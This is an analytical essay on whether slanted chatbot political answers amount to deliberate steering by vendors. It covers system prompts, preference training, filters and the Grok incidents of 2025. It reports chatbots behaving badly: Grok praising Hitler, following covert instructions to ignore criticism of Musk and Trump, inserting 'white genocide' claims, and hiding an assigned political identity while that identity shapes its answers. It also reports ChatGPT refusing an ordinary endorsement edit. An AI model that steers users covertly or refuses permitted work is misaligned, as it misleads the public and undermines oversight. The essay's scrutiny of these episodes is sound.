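# When is a one-sided chatbot answer "deliberate steering"? System prompts, filters, training data and preference training compared

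## The charge of deliberate steering and the layers behind a chatbot answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok now answer political questions for a large public. Surveys collected by CITP Blog (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on the wording. Some of the answers are one-sided. They give or favour one position on a question where informed people disagree, or they withhold one side. Critics often also accuse the vendor, the company or agency that offers the chatbot to the public, of deliberate steering, meaning that it intended the chatbot to favour a side and acted to bring that about. Vendors tend to reply that the slant came from training data, a safety rule that misfired, or an employee who acted alone. These explanations involve different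 stages in producing a reply, and much of the dispute is about whether the stage matters.

Vice President JD Vance made the broadest version of the charge in December 2026, when he told an audience in Alabama that the progressive makers of nearly all powerful models "will embed their worldview into every search, every chat". The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion piece that quotes the speech, says there is "zero evidence" of this. Neither side offers much to examine, unlike a smaller accusation from the same autumn.

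On 12 September 2026 Erica Knight, a publicist and media adviser to FBI Director Kash Patel, posted the results of an experiment with ChatGPT. Knight had asked the chatbot to improve a promotional post she had written about JD Vance. ChatGPT offered a neutral, sourced version instead and added, "I can’t strengthen a political endorsement or assess his suitability for president". When Knight gave it a similar post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ChatGPT rewrote it and called Newsom a formidable candidate for 2028. "The model favors Newsom and censors JD," Knight concluded. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reported the experiment in *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* (2026), which plainly sides with Knight. The story includes no reply from OpenAI, quotes one answer for each politician, and describes Knight's two drafts without quoting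 them.

Even if both replies are genuine, they are hard to reconcile with any single rule. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, allows campaigns to use the tools for everyday writing, and promises politically neutral responses. A publicist polishing one post seems to be doing everyday writing, which would make the Vance refusal the error. If OpenAI also has a stricter rule against polishing endorsements, the Newsom rewrite was the error. Either way, the two replies together break the promise of neutrality. This is weak evidence of a hidden instruction, because *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their makers' published rules, found that models often depart from them.

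### Why the transcript does not settle it

Several causes could have produced these two replies. Someone at OpenAI may have put a rule about endorsements into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users rarely see, and the model may have followed the rule once and missed it once. The caution may have come from preference training, which pushes the chatbot towards answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons. It may also have come from the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learned to predict words, if writing about Vance there was more often hostile or disputed. Or an output filter, which is software outside the model, may have caught one post and let the other through. The refusal offers to work on Vance's record in particular, and a crude keyword filter does not usually compose an offer to suit the request.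 This is weak evidence against a crude filter, but it doesn't count against a more sophisticated filter or any of the other explanations.

Chance can also produce different answers for two politicians. ChatGPT picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse to rewrite a post and then agree to the same request five minutes later. One run per politician therefore can't show whether a difference is systematic. A better test would put the two names into an otherwise identical post, send each version several dozen times from a fresh account, and count the refusals. A lopsided count would establish that the slant is real, but not where it comes from.

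Princeton researchers faced the same limit with far more data than Knight had. Just before the November 2026 midterms, they had ChatGPT users in five states ask whom to vote for, given a stated priority such as the cost of living. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the vote, they asked again in the past tense, and it recommended one in 34 of 616, mostly Democrats. Over the same period, the share of voting-advice answers citing Democracy Works, the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78% to zero. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the new recommendations, the end of the election and the change of tense. The answers alone don't establish which is right, or whether losing the official source caused the change.

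### The four layers, in the order they act

Engineers first gather web pages, books and code, discard what they judge to be junk, decide how much weight to give each kind of source, and train a network on the rest until it predicts the next word well. This base model can continue a passage but does not yet reliably answer questions. If most of the passages that discuss a policy praise it, the model is more likely to continue with praise. The human choices at this layer concern sources, filters and proportions, and the people who make them rarely have a particular political question in mind. Changing those choices means training the model again, which is expensive and takes a large laboratory weeks or months. A vendor that rents another company's model cannot change this layer.

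Post-training, which covers all the training after the base model is built, turns that model into a chatbot. The important part for political slant is preference training. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one under written guidelines. Many thousands of these choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Further training then moves the chatbot towards answers that score well. Written principles can also shape this stage. *SpecEval* describes Anthropic training Claude against what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The chatbot's habits are therefore influenced by the raters, the people who write their guidelines and the engineers who decide how strongly to train towards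 high scores. A further round of training typically takes days or weeks.

The system prompt is ordinary prose that the software adds to the user's message. The answer depends on both, but the model itself doesn't change. The vendor writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model writes its own. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the product developer's instructions, then the user's, and it lets developers and users override most of the defaults. One employee with the right access can edit a system prompt in minutes, and the next conversation will use the new text.

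How quickly an answer changes can help show which layer was altered. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it in the morning, and by the next day, as The New Republic recounts, Grok was naming low fertility instead. Pretraining a model takes much longer than a day, so the change must have been made at a later layer. The system prompt is the most obvious candidate, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in the same month that it had new wording instructing Grok to assume some media information is biased. But the timing doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible, because a short burst of extra training can also be quick.

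The output filter is the last layer, between the model and the screen. It can pass the model's answer unchanged, shorten it, replace it with a stock refusal or block it. Some filters match words against a list; others use a small classifier, a program that sorts text by topic or risk. Safety staff, lawyers or (in some countries) officials decide what the filter should catch, and an engineer can change a word list as quickly as a system prompt. A filter that only deletes cannot add an opinion, but it can make an answer one-sided by removing the other side. The model may therefore have written a balanced reply that no user saw.

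Outsiders can partly separate the layers by putting the same questions to a model through the consumer app and through the programming interface (API) that developers use, which usually leaves out the app's system prompt and some of its safeguards. A slant that appears only in the app probably comes from something the vendor added around the model, while one that appears in both probably comes from training. The method is rough, as a dispute before the midterms showed. A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had found many errors in Claude's answers on voting rules, and Anthropic objected that part of the test ran through the API, where key safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit told reporters that it had compared the API with the web version and got similar results, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

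### Retrieved pages and the user's own history

Two further sources of slant belong to none of the four layers. One is the web. Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. A good part of the answer to such questions therefore comes from whatever pages the search returned that day, some of them written by people with a stake in the election. A joint congressional letter to AI companies, published by Rep. Lawler's office as *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026), blames slant on this rather than on the companies' aims. It argues that a voter gets an answer shaped by whichever side did most "to flood the information environment".

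NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) documents a case of such flooding. A network of 37 websites, nearly all registered within the same eight minutes, promoted mostly Democratic candidates, and ten of the sites posed as local newspapers. The Kalamazoo Beacon, one of the ten, had published 16 stories, all about a single House candidate. NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, which cited the network in 19 of its answers, usually alongside better sources. Gemini never cited it, but also declined to answer seven times. NPR asked each question only once, so the counts would probably change on a second try. This is still a very clear case of deliberate steering, because the sites' unknown operator meant the answers to lean. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI did the steering, though one can fault it for letting the sites into its search when a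 competitor did not.

The other source is memory, the feature that lets a chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. CITP Blog measured its effect between 31 October and 3 November 2026 with 160 users, who put the same election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting showed how much answers vary anyway. Two AI judges from different companies, not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. In 19% of comparisons, the version written with memory leaned towards the user's side by a point or more, relative to the version without it, and in 14% it leaned away by that much. This small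 effect is not statistically clear for Republican users alone. A repeat after the election with 167 users found a shift of 0.08 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

So two neighbours can get differently slanted answers from the same model at the same time without anyone at OpenAI choosing a side for either of them. Memory is a poor explanation for Knight's case, though. If the chatbot had stored anything about a publicist who works for a Trump appointee, the audit suggests it would have leaned very slightly towards Vance.

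### How much fault "deliberate" implies

People make deliberate choices at every layer. They choose the web pages, write the raters' guidelines and approve the filter. If that were enough to make a slant deliberate, every slant would qualify and the word would distinguish nothing. The charge of deliberate steering therefore requires that someone made a choice in order to slant the answer. A demand that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent to four AI companies in 2025 shows how broad the charge becomes without that requirement. Bailey wanted "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that this could cover virtually every document about training a language model.

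Criminal law has terms for this distinction. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, grades fault by state of mind. A person acts purposely when they want the result, and knowingly when they want something else but are practically certain that the result will follow. They act recklessly when they see a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligently when they fail to see such a risk but a reasonable person would have seen it. By these grades, a vendor acted purposely if it wanted the chatbot to lean, knowingly if it did not want the lean but knew that the product had one, recklessly if it suspected a lean and released the product without checking, and negligently if it never thought about the matter but a careful vendor would have.

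In ordinary speech, "deliberate" covers purpose but not recklessness or negligence, so a critic who can show only carelessness has a real complaint, but not one about deliberate steering. Whether the word also covers knowledge is disputed. In favour of including knowledge, the Code treats a killing as murder whether the killer acted purposely or knowingly, and a company that is certain what its product will do to millions of readers can hardly call the result an accident. Against that, a surgeon knows that an operation will leave a scar, but nobody says the surgeon set out to scar the patient. Similarly, a vendor might knowingly accept a slant it did not choose if every correction it tried made the model's answers less accurate. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy against distorting outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" is worded in terms of purpose, and adds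 concealment.

Knight's word "censors" is a claim about purpose. Other evidence makes a lean in ChatGPT believable. For example, Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on 80% of political questions. But a lean is compatible with all four grades of fault, and with no fault if even a careful vendor would have missed it.

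### One answer on the minimum wage, four times over

An invented case helps distinguish the layers and the grades of fault. A user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot replies, "Yes. A higher minimum wage lifts the pay of the poorest workers and reduces their reliance on public support." Economists disagree about how many jobs or working hours a given rise eliminates, and about who loses them. The reply is one-sided because it leaves all of this out. Suppose four vendors each produce this exact reply, each at a different layer.

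The first vendor's chatbot got its slant from the pretraining corpus. The engineers collected free web text, which included many campaign pages and opinion columns in favour of a wage rise but few articles from paywalled economics journals. Nobody on the team had wages in mind. The second vendor's corpus was balanced, but its guidelines told raters to reward clear and direct answers, and the raters kept preferring a warm "yes" to three paragraphs of "it depends". The reward model learned this preference, and training passed it on to the chatbot. At the third vendor, an employee added an instruction to the system prompt to make the case for higher wages on questions about pay. The fourth vendor's model wrote a balanced reply with a second paragraph about lost jobs, but a filter meant to keep upsetting talk of redundancy away from users matched the phrase "job losses" and deleted the paragraph.

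The user sees the same two sentences every time. Most people would call only the third vendor's conduct deliberate, and as the stories are told, they would be right. But small changes to the stories can change who is at fault, even when the slant comes from the same layer. If the first vendor's engineers removed the business press from the training data to get this answer, they would be steering deliberately, by a slow and expensive but effective method. If the third vendor's employee wrote only "be supportive of people who are struggling", thinking of tone and not wage policy, the system prompt would produce the same slant through negligence at worst. The fourth vendor's filter could come from a nervous customer-service team, or from a minister who does not want voters to read about job losses before an election.

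## System prompts: written instructions and what they prove

A system prompt changes an answer without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model writes one word at a time, and the probability of each possible next word depends on the weights and all the text so far, including the system prompt. In the minimum-wage example, the third vendor's system prompt opens with an instruction to argue for higher wages. This makes "Yes" a much more likely first word, and the model then generates later words that fit a reply beginning with "Yes".

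The same fact can also have more effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to describe heterosexual people. Its description was secular when the user's message included "I am a Christian", but it called heterosexuality part of God's design when the system prompt included "You are talking to a Christian".

Every new conversation uses the current system prompt, so an edit reaches all of the product's users at once, and restoring the old text undoes it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a series of changes that xAI made to the prompt for one Grok feature within a single week. People can also read a system prompt, unlike a set of weights, so it is the most likely place for a critic to find a written record of what a vendor intended.

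### How far the prompt alone moves political answers

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the answers of seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, moved when only the system prompt changed. The researchers wrote twelve political personas of 70 to 250 words each, ranging from moderate to hardline, and used each in turn as the system prompt. A thirteenth condition had no persona. In every condition, each model answered each of 70 questionnaire items ten times, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a total of 63,700 answers.

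On economic questions, the persona accounted for 88% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 2.5%. On social questions, the figures were 93% and 0.7%. Most of the remaining variation arose because some models' scores moved further than others' under the same persona.

The personas' share is high partly because Bućan and colleagues chose personas from all over the political map, as they acknowledge. Twelve mild prompts would have produced a smaller share. In an earlier study that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. The low figure for the models is more informative. If one vendor had trained its model to resist political instructions, that model's answers would have stayed the same while the others' changed, and the differences between models would have been larger. Refusals stayed at about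 1% even when the prompt explicitly allowed them, but a model that has to pick one label can't write the long, hedged answer it might give a real user.

Other models have been harder to move. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to cast models as left-wing or right-wing political advisers and asked them 200 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 and most of the small models changed few answers. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2 changed many more, though their average probability of answering "yes" moved much less. Adding the adviser's positions on nine specific topics made little difference. The age of the models probably explains part of the gap between this study and that of Bućan and colleagues, whose long personas, written as "You believe...", may explain more of it.

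Researchers invented the prompts used in both experiments, whereas the New York Times tested prompts that xAI had actually used. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, adding the system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By the 11 July 2025 version, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

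This shows that much of the slant comes from the system prompt, which the timing of Grok's changes alone could not show. The Decoder goes further and attributes the slant to "deliberate editorial choices". The counts alone don't establish that. If xAI wanted Grok further right across the board, a third of the answers went against that aim. Judging what xAI wanted requires reading the instructions and finding out why people wrote them.

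### When the instruction contains the conclusion

Some system prompts leave little doubt that the steering is deliberate. For *Don't Change My View*, an experiment on detecting political manipulation, Kröger and Barkett (2025) wrote system prompts that cast a model as a believer in a conspiracy theory, such as that Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. A company that put such a prompt into a public chatbot would be steering deliberately on any definition, because the prompt contains both the conclusion and the plan to hide it. The Grok edits of February and May 2025, which concerned criticism of Musk and Trump and claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, come close to this. The dispute there is about whether the company or a lone employee was responsible.

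An instruction on a political subject is not always steering, though. The programmer Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks in June 2026. The passage gives the dates, instructs Claude to give a fair account without personal opinions, and refers users to Anthropic's own statement for more. The referral slightly favors Anthropic, which was a party to the episode. But it would be an exaggeration to call this deliberate steering, because the dates are matters of fact and the prompt also has Claude look for newer information when it can search.

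An instruction is harder to judge when it tilts the evidence without stating the conclusion. In June 2025 Grok answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By early July, Grok's prompt included the sentence "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and encouragement to make politically incorrect claims. When the Times replayed the July prompt, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in the same week Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

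Musk complained about a particular answer and blamed the media for it, and xAI then changed how Grok treated the media. This sequence is much better evidence of purpose than the new wording alone, which didn't mention political violence or Democrats. Musk's best defence is that he thought the old answer was false and wanted it corrected. Correcting an error is not steering, even when one side likes the result. But research supported the old answer, and a general instruction to distrust the media is a strange way to correct one statistic.

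### An instruction about manner: Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the @grok account, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the language model. This means xAI had changed the software that prepares the text before the model receives it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change added instructions xAI had retired and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

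xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, and Willison (2025) copied them out. One began "You tell it like it is" and continued "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." There was also an instruction to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information the post already contained.

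All three lines concern the manner of Grok's replies. xAI says they led to praise of Hitler because Grok put being engaging ahead of its usual values and copied the tone of the thread it was answering. If earlier posts contained hate speech, xAI says, Grok continued in the same vein when it should have refused. This explanation fits how such models work, because the thread is part of the text the model continues. An instruction to reflect the thread's tone therefore makes hateful words more likely when the thread is already hateful.

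This explanation may be incomplete. The line about offending people is missing from the prompt history xAI had published, as Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so outsiders can't check when the company added or removed it. A similar line did appear in Grok's public instructions, which xAI updated over the 4 July weekend so that Grok would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Willison at first suspected this line and the one about media bias. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, doubted that any prompt could fully explain the posts, because a small edit doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually sensitive to small prompt edits, and "independent of the language model" describes where the edit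 happened but not everything that caused the posts.

If xAI's account is true, whoever wrote the line about offending "people who are politically correct" chose a target that is mostly on the left, so it is plausible to call a mocking tone towards that side deliberate steering. But wanting a rude chatbot doesn't imply wanting one that praises Hitler, and nobody has produced evidence that xAI wanted that.

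Whether xAI was reckless about that second result depends on what its staff realised. The bot replied in public to strangers, some of whom post hate speech, and the instructions had it adopt their tone. A similar setup had already failed in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages. In May, xAI had also promised round-the-clock monitoring. But if a code change really restored the old lines by accident, nobody decided that night to run the risk, and the failure to test the update looks like negligence. Recklessness would fit better if xAI had stopped using the lines because they caused trouble but left them where an update could restore them.

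The published instruction is easier to assess, because xAI adopted it on purpose. If an authorised instruction has an unwanted result, it is steering only to the extent that its author wanted a slant. Otherwise, the fault depends on what the vendor foresaw, which can change after release. The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. By then the company had seen its chatbot fail disastrously, but its investigation had blamed other lines, so it may have sincerely thought this one safe. It would have a weaker excuse if the same thing happened again.

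### No instruction at all: Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tried this on a paid account with the question "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The visible record of Grok's reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the ground that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel". In another user's test it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

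Willison found no hidden instruction telling Grok to follow Musk. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which called for sources representing all parties on controversial questions, and the instructions for its search tool did not mention Musk either. Willison guessed that the model turned to Musk's views because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. Changing "who do you" to "who should one" in the question produced a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides, which fits this guess. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok also searched for his views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

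xAI's explanation was nearly the same as Willison's. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company said, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but it knew that xAI had built it and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. By 13 July the system prompt contained a note that this was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI added a line that began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

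Here the system prompt served to suppress a slant that had probably come from training, so it is poor evidence of steering. The visible searches, the variation between runs and the quick correction also suggest that the slant wasn't deliberate. They don't exclude a deliberate choice during training, and xAI had published no system card, the document in which vendors usually describe how they trained and tested a model. Still, Willison reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt with one of the most predictable questions for a chatbot, which a careful vendor would have tried before release.

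### Asking the chatbot about its own prompt

Willison relied partly on Grok's own copy of its instructions, which is evidence that needs care. A model can copy its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input, but it has no such access to its training or to a filter that runs after it has finished answering. It also generates the copy as it would any other answer, by picking likely words, so a made-up prompt can look just like a real one.

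A report about Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, shows how little a single exchange can prove. A user asked for the system prompt, and the model said it couldn't show it. The user then asked a leading question, whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and the model answered "Yes". Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then added that the screen might have failed to display the prompt's formatting marks. He later suggested that the text some users did obtain may have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

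A model's silence about an influence on its answers proves even less. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes experiments in which a model played a Democrat or a Republican while answering a political questionnaire. When instructed to hide this identity, the model never mentioned it in its written reasoning, but the identity influenced its answers at least as much as before.

Repeated requests can help show whether a chatbot is revealing its real instructions. Willison asked ChatGPT for the instructions behind its study mode in several ways and got the same text each time, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up. Kröger and Barkett tested for prompt changes without asking about the prompt, by collecting answers to the same few questions before and after a possible change. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged each batch and measured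 how similar the averages were. Then they shuffled the answers between the batches many times to see how much difference chance alone would produce. With Grok 4's real system prompt as the starting point, the test detected all 37 altered versions and flagged none of the 13 unaltered ones. However, it requires a sample from before the change, and a new model or filter could also trigger it.

### What published prompts reveal, and who publishes them

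After the May episode, xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI Futures Project welcomed this in *Make The Prompt Public* and argued that users have a right to know what an AI is doing. Publication allowed critics to quote the instruction about media bias and check whether Grok 4's prompt mentioned Musk. A dated series of prompts also makes replays like the one by the Times much easier.

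A published prompt can't clear a vendor of deliberate steering. The line that xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the public collection, which the company updated by hand. A chatbot's answers can also change while its prompt stays the same. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that further training or some other control caused the difference.

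xAI's collection has since gone stale. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, and in September 2026 SpaceXAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts, though the company had updated other projects there that same month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a nonprofit, puts the last update in December 2025. Either way, the collection is unlikely to match what Grok runs on now. Bućan and colleagues were already testing Grok 4.3 in May 2026.

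Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. It leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and the published prompts don't apply to the API. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish no system prompts for their deployed models. A model used through the API may also have a hidden system prompt. When Willison asked GPT-5 through the API for the current date, without supplying it, the model answered correctly, so OpenAI was apparently adding a prompt of its own.

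Regulators may see system prompts that the public does not. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including the system prompt in their report on each covered model. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the code does not require the companies to publish the prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment.

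## "Unauthorized modification": testing a vendor's explanation

Even when an instruction clearly tells a chatbot to favour a side, the vendor can say that whoever wrote it wasn't authorized to. xAI gave this explanation twice in 2025, for edits to Grok's system prompt made less than three months apart. If the explanation is true, someone steered Grok deliberately, but the company didn't. Outsiders have very little evidence to check it against.

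### February 2025: sources Grok had to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025 and had trouble with it at once. Users posted answers in which Grok said that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the quick fix was a new line in the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. Grok was also naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. So staff at xAI had just seen the company use the prompt to suppress one embarrassing answer about these two men, and they had another in front of them.

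By Sunday 23 February, users had found a further instruction in Grok's visible reasoning on who spreads the most disinformation on X: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Grok still called Musk a "notable contender", according to a Business Insider report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog.

Babuschkin confirmed the instruction that day. He wrote that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone at the company because they thought it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes another post in which he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

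Babuschkin announced no reforms. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025), he argued that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok, and that "the system is working as it should". Users did catch the edit quickly, which partly supports his argument. But The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin said that line was only meant to keep the prompt from accidentally appearing in answers.

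### May 2025: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

On 13 May, in the week the United States admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road and commented "So many crosses". The original poster had claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reports that X users asked Grok whether this was true, and Grok answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X.

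For several hours that Wednesday, the bot answered questions about HBO's name change or a baseball player's salary with paragraphs on "white genocide" in South Africa and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC got the same kind of reply from several accounts. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent the bot a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph about white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press, whose report ran in Newsday (2025), that the replies kept making nearly identical points. This suggested to Golbeck that someone had written the answer in and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

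The replies had stopped by Thursday, and someone had deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday, xAI said in a statement that an "unauthorized modification" had dictated Grok's answer on a political subject, and that this "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". The company said it had investigated thoroughly, and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

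The widely repeated phrase "rogue employee" has a less reliable source. Grok used it in a reply to xAI's statement, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. xAI had described the modification but not the person who made it, an omission Gizmodo noted. In February, Babuschkin had said that Musk was not involved, but xAI's May statement included no such assurance.

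### What xAI left out, and what has emerged since

xAI did not say who made the May edit or how that person got round the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed. It didn't publish the text of the edit either. The only version comes from Grok, which told users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as fact and to bring it up "even if the query is unrelated". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, which quotes Grok's wording, warns that Grok may have made it up. Such instructions do fit the off-topic replies. They fit the content less well, because Grok often called the claim "highly controversial" when the supposed instruction was to treat it as real. In one reply preserved by the AI Incident Database, Grok even complained that the instruction conflicted with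 its design.

It is also unclear how much the edit explains. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI blamed the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether the edit and the Holocaust answer were connected. The prompt that xAI published on GitHub on 15 May included the line "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Approved wording like that could encourage doubt about a figure found in mainstream histories, so it, rather than the unauthorised edit, may have caused the answer.

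Later reporting has added little about either edit. The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation states as fact that a staffer acted unilaterally in May, but gives no evidence beyond xAI's account. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in Santa Clara County in June 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned that Grok posed risks of discrimination, misinformation and help with dangerous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) dates the firing to September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present safety concerns to the leadership. These untested allegations concern xAI's priorities and do not address who edited a prompt.

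An investigator with legal powers could demand the edit records, but none is known to have done so. Regulators have focused on a different issue. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026, and the worldwide scrutiny of xAI that The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes centred on sexualised images made with Grok.

### Tests of the excuse

An employee can only bypass a review that exists. In February, Babuschkin said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone", while The Decoder reported that it slipped through a review before a larger update. If a reviewer looked at the line and missed it, the edit went through the company's own procedure and Babuschkin's description is misleading. If there was no review, it's unclear what rule the employee broke. In May, xAI said more definitely that someone had "circumvented" an existing review process for prompt changes.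 The edit was made at 3:15 in the morning, which would suit someone trying to avoid review, but it was also early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land. Gizmodo emphasizes this coincidence but concedes that it has no proof he was involved, and the time is consistent with either explanation.

Logs would be far more useful. Software companies usually keep text like this in a version-control system, which records the account behind each change, the time and the exact wording. xAI knew to within minutes when the May edit happened, so it presumably had such a record, but it isn't known to have shown one to any outsider. In February, people could read the offending instruction in Grok's reasoning, which confirmed what the edit did but not who wanted it. The GitHub collection began only after the May edit, so it doesn't document either change.

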